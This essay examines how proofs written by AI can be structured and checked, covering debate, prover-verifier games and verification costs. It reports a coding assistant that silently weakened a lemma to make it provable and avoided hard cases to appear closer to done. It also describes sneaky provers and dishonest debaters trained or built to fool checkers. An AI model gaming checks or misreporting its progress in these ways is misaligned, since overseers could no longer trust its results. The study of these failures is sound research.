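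The theorem's proof breaks down at a = 1 with ε = 0.3. For x = 0.99, N = 230 is large enough, but f₂₃₀ is within 0.1 of its value at 1 only for x above about 0.99954, so 0.99 is not "close enough" to a. The point 0.9996 is close enough, but f₂₃₀(0.9996) is about 0.91, while f(0.9996) is 0. Raising N to 5,756 makes it large enough for x = 0.9996, but then only points above about 0.99998 are close enough to a.

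Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a theorem of this kind, about sums of infinite series, in 1821, and Niels Henrik Abel pointed out an exception in 1826. Historians still disagree about which reading Cauchy intended. Today any good student or model would recognize the theorem as false before reading the proof, but in research nobody knows in advance whether a theorem is true.

A rule that authors must state every quantifier (every "for all" and "there is") forces a choice between two versions of Lemma 1:

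```
Pointwise: For every x in [0, 1] and every ε > 0, there is an N such that,
           for every n ≥ N, fₙ(x) is within ε of f(x).
Uniform:   For every ε > 0, there is an N such that, for every x in [0, 1]
           and every n ≥ N, fₙ(x) is within ε of f(x).
```

N may depend on anything introduced before it. If the author states Lemma 1 pointwise, they cannot choose N before x in the theorem's proof, and whoever checks that proof should reject it. If the author states Lemma 1 uniformly, it no longer follows from the definition of a limit. Either way, the gap is now inside a single module, and someone can find it by reading only that module.

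Barkallah and colleagues use two rules for ambiguity. For competition proofs, the rewriter must make every assertion unambiguous, and the module checker must reject a proof that uses a term with different meanings. For First Proof solutions, the checker should accept an ambiguous term if some coherent reading makes every use of it correct. The second rule is safe for a referee who reads the whole proof, because no single reading makes both modules above correct. It is riskier when modules are checked separately, because each checker may find a different coherent reading.

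### The theorem and its definitions

The easiest way to make the false theorem provable is to add a premise that one N works for every x. Every module then passes, and the proof is correct, but it proves a different theorem. Checking the modules separately cannot detect this, because those checks take the top statement as given.

This is why the First Proof test includes a separate comparison of the submission with the problem. In this comparison, the model must ignore terseness and check only scope. It must reject any submission that adds a hypothesis, weakens the conclusion, covers only a special case or handles only one of two required alternatives.

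A wrong definition is harder to notice. It affects every module that uses it, even though the reasoning in those modules may be flawless. One First Proof problem asked for a proof that certain operator algebras are properly proximal. The submitted solution relied on an existing theory in which a "boundary piece" is, roughly, a collection of operators that count as negligible. The referees found the solution's definition of boundary pieces incorrect and imprecise. Part of it describes the elements of a boundary piece X as "treated as X-compact operators", which is circular and gives the reader no condition to check.

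To catch errors in definitions, the checker in the First Proof test has to list every nontrivial term. If the proof does not define a term, the checker must find a definition in a credible source and quote it. Differences in notation do not count as errors. A human referee can also test the definition on an example already known to satisfy it or fail it.

### Overstated conclusions and missing cases

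A lemma can change between its proof and its use. In the olympiad proof, a lemma that ruled out having both d and −d turned into a claim that all nonzero elements have the same sign. Often only a quantifier changes. Barkallah and colleagues warn their checker about proofs that take a result that holds for almost every x (all except a negligible set) and use it for every x.

Citing a lemma by number makes this mistake easy, because the reader has to remember or look up what the lemma states. If the author restates the lemma's conclusion in the same words where it is used, the checker has two sentences to compare.

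Other errors come from leaving something out. Barkallah and colleagues' collection of corrected arXiv papers includes one by Guillaume Rond. In Lemma 5, he claimed that one set lies inside another set defined by two equations, but his proof did not consider one of the equations. He wrote in his correction that the error affected the main result and that he did not know whether the result was true.

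Missing cases turn up in formal work too. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, wrote a long proof in the proof assistant Rocq under Paraskevopoulou's guidance. The theorem is that one stage of a compiler (a program that translates code from one language to another) does not change what the code does. The main proof had thirteen cases.

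In one of them, the model assumed that certain variables were always different. They can be equal, so the proof needed another case. This would be easy to miss in prose, because readers tend to assume that different letters stand for different things. In Rocq, the false assumption was in the last two placeholders of the main proof, which the model had left to fill in later. Once the model identified the problem, it fixed the proof.

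The phrase "without loss of generality" can also hide a missing case. To prove that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides, Euclid supposes that the sides AB and AC are unequal, then continues, "Let AB be greater." He omits the case in which AC is greater, which follows by exchanging the names B and C. In the formal proof that Mao and colleagues produced, this symmetry is a separate claim with its own proof. If the roles of B and C had differed, that proof would have failed. In Lamport's Q.E.D. step, an author who splits a proof into cases must likewise prove that the cases cover every possibility.

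### Unproved leaves, citations and uneven modules

At the lowest level, an author can still write "by a standard argument" or simply assert the claim. Another First Proof problem was to determine whether a certain order-reversing map exists for matroids, which are abstract structures modelled on linear independence. Order-reversing means that if one object lies inside another, the image of the second must lie inside the image of the first.

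The submitted solution stated that its map carries the relevant relation to the reversed one, and called this "precisely the asserted reversal". The referees objected that it gave no calculation or argument for this. Reversing the order was a large part of the problem, so the solution had assumed one of the things it needed to prove.

A format can require a proof under every step, but its rules cannot easily separate routine omissions from serious ones. When the First Proof checker fills a small gap, it may assume standard background facts that an expert would accept without citation, unless the fact is the crux of the claim. It must record what it filled in and how, so that a reviewer can see how much of the argument came from the checker. Without this record, a strong model could prove a missing step and credit it to the author.

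Citations create another gap when the author does not check that a cited theorem applies. Proof methods also have hypotheses that need checking, as in the compiler proof. To show that a program that runs forever still does so after translation, researchers often limit the number of steps each version can take, called its fuel, and prove that whenever the original runs out, the translation also runs out when given at least as much fuel. This method fails if the translation can finish in fewer steps than the original.

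In the compiler stage that Claude Code was working on, a translated program could take fewer steps than the original. For example, applying one variable to another takes three steps in the original language and two after translation. With a limit of two steps, the original runs out of steps, but the translation finishes with that limit or any larger one. The model found this counterexample itself. Paraskevopoulou thinks that different rules for counting steps could make the method work, but she left that for later, so the finished theorem covers only programs that terminate.

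The First Proof checker goes through the hypotheses of every cited theorem and must record its findings even when it accepts the module. It must also confirm that the source's conclusion is the one the proof uses and that the theorem concerns the same kind of object.

An author may also divide a proof so unevenly that one module contains all the difficulty. Barkallah and colleagues tell the rewriter to separate arguments of different kinds, but a short module can still contain the one hard claim, as the matroid solution shows. Paraskevopoulou noticed that Claude Code sometimes chose easier cases and avoided difficult placeholders, so the number of finished cases could make a proof look closer to completion than it was.

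A grader can assume each module's claim in turn and ask how much of the theorem is left to prove. If assuming one claim makes the theorem nearly trivial, that module deserves most of the grader's time.

### Errors that disappear in translation

Rewriting a proof can hide gaps that were visible in the original. LeanSide, for example, sometimes corrected a student's slip while translating the proof into Lean. Rewriting in natural language carries the same risk. The First Proof rule against adding anything gives "since p<1, p^2<p" as an example of a forbidden addition, presumably because earlier rewrites had added such reasons.

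A rewriter can also hide an error by changing a name. If an AI-written proof refers to an object that does not exist, and the rewriter replaces its name with a generic description, the result may read like ordinary mathematics and leave a checker no suspicious name to look up. Barkallah and colleagues list this among the changes that their check of the whole rewrite should catch.

A rewritten proof needs to be compared with the original as a whole, as well as module by module. The module-by-module comparison starts from the modules that exist, so it can miss a definition or an admission of incompleteness that the rewriter left out altogether. The whole-text comparison still relies on a model noticing the omission.

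In a formal proof, the corresponding danger is a statement that is too weak. When Claude Code ran into the problem with fuel, it at first silently removed the requirement that the translation's fuel be at least as large as the original's. It then proved the weaker statement by using a fuel of zero.

The weakened statement is nearly empty. With no fuel, any program that needs a step runs out at once, whether or not it would eventually stop, so running out doesn't show that the program would run forever. Rocq correctly accepted the proof, because it did establish the statement in the file. Paraskevopoulou discovered the change when the model reached the top-level theorem, which needed the stronger version.

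The model's first version of the main correctness theorem also omitted the requirement that the theorem hold for every piece of code that might run next. Without this requirement, the proof cannot combine results about parts of a program. The model added it after Paraskevopoulou pointed out the omission.

Using a lemma to prove something else, as happened here, is a good test of whether it is strong enough. But nobody uses the final theorem in this way, so a person has to read it to check that. Freezing the statements also helps. In the system of Mao and colleagues, a program checks that the model has not changed the formal steps that the experts approved, but this does not catch an approved statement that is too weak.

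### When nobody can point to the flaw

Researchers who study debate between AI systems have found a harder problem, in which an argument contains an error that nobody can find. In a debate, two models argue about the answer to a question, and a person judges which is right. To spare the judge from reading the whole argument, one model divides its claim into subclaims and the other chooses one to dispute. They repeat this until the remaining disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle.

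*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one model that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on some input. As the two models trace the calculation, their disagreement narrows to one library call, and then to which version of the library is in use, which the judge can look up. A reader who opens only the doubtful steps of a structured proof works in much the same way.

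*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports tests of such a protocol with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and did not have a solution.

For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A quick test can show that the number is not prime without finding a factor, so the opponent knows that the claim is false. The dishonest debater splits the claim into a thousand subclaims, each stating that there is no prime factor in a particular range. Together the ranges cover every possible factor smaller than the number itself.

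Exactly one subclaim is false, but identifying it would require locating a factor, and nobody knows how to do that for a number of this size, so the opponent has to guess. The subclaim it disputes is very probably true, and after further divisions the debate ends with a true statement that some small range contains no factor. The judge checks that statement and finds it true, so the dishonest debater wins.

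In principle, this trick cannot work in a complete proof, because every inference is on the page and a checker who examines them all will find the false one. But the complete version of the factoring argument would have to rule out more numbers than anyone could write down. The trick can therefore work only where the author leaves part of the argument unwritten, for example in a long computation or a leaf that asserts its claim without proving it.

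Merely difficult modules cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose a checker is 99% sure of each of 100 modules and accepts them all. If errors are independent, the probability that every module is correct is only about 37%. Yes-or-no verdicts hide this doubt because no single module looks suspicious.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead propose prover-estimator debate, in which a prover divides the claim into subclaims and an estimator assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks a subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins. In the factoring example, the estimator can express some doubt about every range. The prover does not know where the factor is either, so it cannot show that any probability is unreasonable.

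An honest estimator can provably win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is obfuscated, with computing effort comparable to the prover's. An honest prover, however, is sure to win only if it can divide the problem into subproblems that it can solve and the division is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities have little effect on the main claim. If every workable division is unstable, the protocol rejects the argument even if it is correct. The main theorems also assume that the right answer, whether yes or no, always has a proof that someone could check with the help of human judgement on small questions.

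Long mathematical proofs seem a poor fit for the stability assumption. If a theorem needs all 100 of its lemmas, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the whole proof to 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the assumption for questions that depend on imprecise human judgements, where an argument that needs great precision is suspect anyway. In mathematics, a lemma can be certain, and a grader would not want to reject a correct proof because it has many lemmas. Checking the lemmas in Lean would remove most of the doubt, but those lemmas would then not need the debate.

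Their paper also gives another example of a wrong definition. The main theorem of an earlier preprint was wrong because its definition of stability restricted changes in conditional probabilities (how likely a subclaim is given other information) when it should have restricted the probability of each subclaim on its own. Three of the six authors found and corrected the mistake.

An earlier protocol, which Brown-Cohen and others published in 2024, avoids obfuscation by requiring the debater to write out the full argument in a form that people can judge. In the programming example, the documentation would have to explain every piece of the code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. Lamport asks for much the same thing when he tells authors to expand every doubtful step. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person can judge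 may be too long for an AI system to produce, even when a version that another AI system can judge is quite short.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. It treats obfuscated arguments as the main way the debate itself can fail. It presents prover-estimator debate as promising, but still requires a proof that whichever protocol the developer chooses gives nearly the same results as expanding the whole argument would.

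Brown-Cohen and colleagues liken what an honest prover must supply to good test coverage for a program, where many tests together are convincing even if no single one is. A mathematician can do something similar by giving a second proof of a doubtful lemma or working out numerical examples. A grader can also look for a counterexample to the theorem, as the First Proof checker has to do. A grader who tries xⁿ would see that the theorem about limits is false, even without knowing which module contains the error.

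## Who should write the structure, and what it costs

An AI system that finds a proof usually writes it in prose. If a grader wants numbered steps or modules, the system could write them itself, a second model could rewrite the prose, or a person could do it. The choice affects who can add or hide an error, and who pays for the work.

### The prover, a second model or a person

If the system that finds the proof also writes the modules, there is no earlier proof for them to misrepresent, so nobody has to check that they are faithful. Similarly, in LeanPRM one model writes each prose step together with its Lean step. The drawback is that the prover also decides how to divide the argument, what to state as a premise and what to call obvious, and its developers may have trained it to get its proofs accepted.

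A second model with no stake in the result has less incentive to hide a gap when it writes the structure, but it can change the proof by accident. It may supply a missing reason, or misread a correct step and make it look wrong. If the grader runs this model, the grader pays for it but controls the result. A submitter who runs it could rewrite the same proof twenty times and send in whichever version passes a private copy of the checker.

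A person who rewrites a proof can also fill a gap from memory without noticing, or cite the wrong step, as Lamport did in his proof about the square root of 2. But rewriting often reveals errors, and Lamport and Abadi found them in almost every proof they restructured. Someone who carefully rewrites an AI system's proof has more or less refereed it already, so the structured format then saves work only if other people will check the proof too.

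| Who writes the structure | What may happen to a gap in the argument | How a new error can enter | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system that found the proof | The system words the modules so that the gap is hard to see | The system makes a mistake while fitting its argument to the format | Whoever runs the prover |
| A second model | The model repairs the gap without saying so | The model misreads a correct step | Whoever runs the rewriter, often the grader |
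| A person | The person notices the gap, or fills it from memory | The person misreads or miscites a step | The person, in hours of work |

### What the pseudo-formal pipeline costs

On the competition proofs of Hard2Verify, Barkallah and colleagues made 34,883 calls for 1,600 runs of their pipeline, or about 22 calls per run. Eight runs per proof therefore take about 174 calls, against 8 for the baseline.

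The cost rises less steeply than the number of calls because most of the calls are short. Checking one module cost about 0.6 cents, while one baseline call, which reads the whole proof, cost about 1.9 cents. The pipeline's total of $264, at the standard prices for GPT-5.4 mini, was spread over four stages:

| Stage | Calls | Cost | Share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the proof as modules | 1,600 | $66.14 | 25% |
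| Checking that the modules are faithful | 15,826 | $70.01 | 26% |
| Checking the modules | 15,857 | $91.70 | 35% |
| Calibration | 1,600 | $36.40 | 14% |

If the prover wrote the modules itself, the grader could skip the first two stages. Grading would then cost about $128, a little over four times the baseline instead of nine times, and the prover would pay for the extra writing. Barkallah and colleagues expect this writing to be a small burden compared with finding a correct proof, but they have not measured it.

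The calibrator's job would change too. In the First Proof test, the calibrator could dismiss an objection only by quoting the original proof. If the prover wrote the modules, there would be no separate original to quote, and the calibrator could at most point to another module. Most objections would then stand, including mistaken ones.

With a single rewrite for all eight runs, as in the First Proof test, the pipeline would cost about $145 at the Hard2Verify prices.

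The real figure for rewriting is probably higher than the table shows, because the accounts probably leave out repeated attempts. They list exactly one rewrite per run, although the pipeline allows up to three when the faithfulness check finds a discrepancy. Removing the check made the results slightly worse, so it probably did send some rewrites back.

Whole papers cost more. Eight runs on the 100 arXiv papers cost $772 with the pipeline and $76 with the baseline, or $7.72 and $0.76 per paper. The pipeline used about 298,000 input tokens (word fragments) and about 165,000 output tokens in each run, compared with 24,000 and 17,000 for the baseline.

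These sums are small compared with the cost of a referee. If a referee's time is worth $60 an hour, the extra $7 per paper equals seven minutes of work, and the extra cost of about $1.17 per competition proof equals 70 seconds. A referee often needs longer than that to rule out a single false objection, so even a modest reduction in false reports could pay for the pipeline. The comparison would be less favorable for the First Proof setup, which used GPT-5.5 with web search, but Barkallah and colleagues do not give its cost.

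The human side of the comparison is mostly guesswork. Lamport's figure of 40% more vertical space for Spivak's corollary measures length, not the time taken to write or check the proof. Barkallah and colleagues do not report how many hours the First Proof referees spent. Without that data, nobody can work out how much refereeing time a format saves.

### Training a model to write for a checker

Researchers have also tried rewarding provers for producing text that is easy to check. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets this up as a game between two neural networks. The verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover, which is more powerful, sends the verifier a message and is rewarded only when the verifier answers yes, whether or not that is the right answer.

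The verifier should learn from the game a method of checking that is complete and sound. The method is complete if some message convinces the verifier whenever the answer is yes, and sound if no message convinces the verifier when the answer is no.

Whether the players end up with a complete and sound method depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to it and use any difference between the prover's messages in the yes cases and the no cases to say no in the no cases. The prover therefore does best by sending messages that carry no information. If the verifier commits first, before it sees the particular question, it does best by choosing a complete and sound method, if one is available. The prover's best response is then to send a real proof whenever there is one.

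In one test, each image was a 10 by 10 grid of cells containing a plus sign in one of two colours, and the verifier had to decide whether the plus had a particular colour. The verifier could look at only part of the image, so the prover sent it the location of a plus of that colour if there was one. Otherwise the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch, and the verifier looked there and rejected it.

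Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and trained the prover further to fool it. They compared it with a verifier that had trained alongside a cooperative prover, one that always argued for the right answer. The cooperative pair's verifier had learned to take the prover's word, and it now accepted every false claim. The verifier from the game accepted none. (The paper tabulates these results as precisions of 0 and 1, but its text also calls them specificity, the share of false claims rejected. Since both verifiers had perfect recall, only specificity makes sense.)

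A grader who publishes a format before anyone submits a proof resembles the verifier who commits first. But the theorem also requires a sound method of checking, and layout rules alone are not sound, because a false proof can follow all of them. The soundness has to come from how the grader judges each module.

### The accuracy lost to legibility

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had language models from the GPT-4 family play a version of this game on grade-school word problems with known answers. Legibility here means how easily a reader can tell whether a solution is correct.

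The researchers prompted one prover model to be either helpful, meaning it should write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, or sneaky, meaning it should write incorrect solutions that the verifier would accept. The verifier was a much smaller model, typically a thousandth of the prover's size as measured by compute. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from the earlier provers, then trained a new prover against it.

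For comparison, another prover was trained only to get the answers right. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as training went on.

The helpful prover from the game did better on legibility. By the end, it solved considerably more problems than the model before training, and contractors judged its solutions just as accurately. But it solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correct answers, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the one trained only for correct answers.

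Kirchner and colleagues did not prescribe any layout. The solutions became more orderly because a small model had to be able to check them. This suggests that training against a weak checker can teach some structure without formatting rules, at least for short arithmetic problems.

With a verifier ten times smaller than usual, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover was accurate, but its solutions were also hard to read. The researchers say that other training settings might have changed this. They also suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. This would be a concern in the pseudo-formal pipeline, where one model rewrites the proof and checks the modules, if the same model had also written the proof.

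The contractors' 45 seconds per solution is also far less time than refereeing takes. A reader can check a few lines of arithmetic in that time, but not whether a cited theorem applies.

### Letting one model solve and another write

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that part of the tax arose because the prover's solution was both its working and its explanation, so training it to explain clearly also restricted how it could reason. They proposed training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution so that a person can check it.

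Kim and Lee tried this with small models. They first trained a solver, based on Llama-2-7b-chat, for correct answers alone. They then kept the solver fixed and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller verifier would accept them. A second, "sneaky" translator was given the right answer and had the task of writing convincing solutions that reach a wrong answer.

On 1,024 test problems, translation barely reduced accuracy, from 57.0% for the solver's solutions to 56.9% for the translated ones. A single prover trained to be both correct and convincing, following Kirchner and colleagues, got 22.3% right.

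The gap between 56.9% and 22.3% probably exaggerates the benefit. The single prover had to write its checkable solution without any working beforehand, and Kim and Lee say this could be another main cause of its poor accuracy. They also did not have people judge the translations. They observe only that the solutions became shorter and more structured during training.

Their definition of a faithful translation is much weaker than the one a proof grader needs. A translation counts as faithful if it reaches the same final answer as the solver, and 99.8% did. The translator could therefore replace a bad argument with a good one and still be faithful. That is an improvement for a user who only wants a correct solution, but a user who wants to know whether the solver's argument works can no longer tell from the translation.

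A proof has no final answer to compare. The nearest equivalent would be to require the translator to prove the same theorem, but it could still change everything else. Training would also give the translator an incentive to cover up gaps, because the verifier's approval is part of its reward. Kim and Lee limit this by never giving the translator a positive reward when the solver's answer was wrong, but this requires an answer key. For grading, a better example to follow is the untrained rewriter in the pseudo-formal pipeline, which is told not to repair anything.

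A model can also be prompted to write lemmas without being trained to. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) has a model rewrite a candidate solution as a theorem with self-contained lemmas before judging it. For each lemma, the model first notes the assumptions and definitions it needs. The prompt asks for lemmas that are easy to verify both on their own and where the final proof uses them. According to Barkallah and colleagues, the same work found that a model judges its own solutions more accurately when it has more of them to choose from, partly because a larger pool tends to contain proofs that are easy for the model to check.

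A fourth way to get checkable proofs is therefore to generate many and keep a clear one. This avoids the risk that a rewriter will change or omit part of the argument. But the prover has to generate the discarded proofs too, and a model would not always notice an error in the kind of proof it readily approves.

### Learning the layout without the rigour

If a developer rewards a system for passing a format's checks, the system may learn to pass them without writing correct proofs. Layout rules are the easiest to satisfy this way, since a model can number its steps, list its dependencies and end with "Q.E.D." without proving anything. A faulty proof is less likely to pass a check of each module, but training is in effect a long search for faulty proofs that do.

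Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one kind of faulty module 10% of the time. If a prover tries 20 different wordings of the fault and the checker's mistakes are independent, at least one wording passes with probability 88%. The 10% error rate, measured on proofs that nobody had optimized, would then be a poor guide to how often the prover gets the fault accepted. A submitter who keeps rewriting a proof until it passes gets the same advantage without any training.

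The scoring rule also matters. If the reward is the share of modules that pass, a proof with 19 trivial modules and one unproved claim that contains all the difficulty earns 95%. A developer should therefore reward only complete proofs. But then the system rarely earns a reward on hard problems, so it gets little guidance on them.

Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover with the verifier's score as its only reward. In each round, the prover eventually learned to score well with wrong solutions, and the researchers stopped when fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. They then added these solutions to the verifier's training data and started again. In most cases the prover needed longer to find a weakness in later rounds. Eventually, the full 8,000 training steps were not enough for it to find one in some of the verifiers, which had up to a hundredth of its size. Contractors did not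 judge the resulting solutions any more accurately, though that part was a pilot study with design flaws.

Another of their experiments was more relevant to layout. They changed the reward so that the helpful prover earned the verifier's score only for correct solutions, and the sneaky prover only for incorrect ones. Over successive rounds, the verifier did not consistently become harder for the sneaky prover to fool. The researchers suspect that the two provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style instead of learning to check the mathematics, but they did not confirm this.

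Mahdavi and colleagues suspected that their trained grader similarly relied on style. Claude Code's weakened lemma about fuel passed Rocq's check but did not serve its purpose.

None of these cases shows a model learning a proof format without the rigour, because nobody rewarded the models for using one. They do show that a checker under pressure can approve incorrect work. Retraining the checker on its own failures helped in grade-school mathematics, where an answer key reveals each failure. For research proofs, experts or a proof assistant would have to find the failures, so retraining would take much more work.

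### An experiment on required formats

Barkallah and colleagues tested what happens when a grader restructures a finished proof. They left training provers to write modules for future work, and neither Kirchner and colleagues nor Kim and Lee required a particular format. These studies therefore do not show whether requiring one from the prover makes grading cheaper or more accurate. A direct test could have the same prover attempt the same problems under four conditions:

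1. It writes ordinary prose.
2. It writes prose with a reason for every step.
3. It writes modules with declared premises, conclusions and dependencies.
4. It writes ordinary prose, and a second model rewrites this as modules.

Comparing the second and third conditions would separate the effect of the layout from the effect of extra detail, and comparing the third and fourth would show whether the prover or a second model should write the structure.

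Experts with no time limit would label the errors in every proof. Since the format might influence the experts too, the researchers should also plant known errors in some correct proofs, as Ospanov and colleagues did. Other graders, both people and models, would then check randomly assigned proofs, with no grader seeing two proofs of the same theorem. The researchers would record how long the graders took and which errors they reported.

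They would need to count the correct proofs as well as the graders' mistakes. Suppose the prover solves 50 of 100 problems in prose, and graders reject 60% of the 50 flawed proofs, so 20 get through. With modules, suppose it solves only 40, but graders reject 75% of the 60 flawed proofs, so 15 get through. The format would have made grading more reliable, but the prover would have solved ten fewer problems. A journal might accept that trade, while a mathematician who wants a solution might not.

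The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 75%, the researchers would need about 150 flawed proofs per condition. If half of the proofs are flawed, they would need 300 per condition, or 1,200 in all. Grading each proof once, at two hours per proof, would take 2,400 hours, not including the experts' labeling. By comparison, the second round of First Proof produced 39 solutions. A first version could compare only the second and third conditions, which would halve the number of proofs to grade, and use competition problems, which have shorter proofs.

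To test the incentive, the researchers would need a further stage in which they train the prover on a reward for passing the module checks and have experts label a fresh sample of its proofs at regular intervals. If the share of proofs that pass kept rising while the share of correct proofs did not, the prover would be learning to satisfy the checker rather than to prove theorems.
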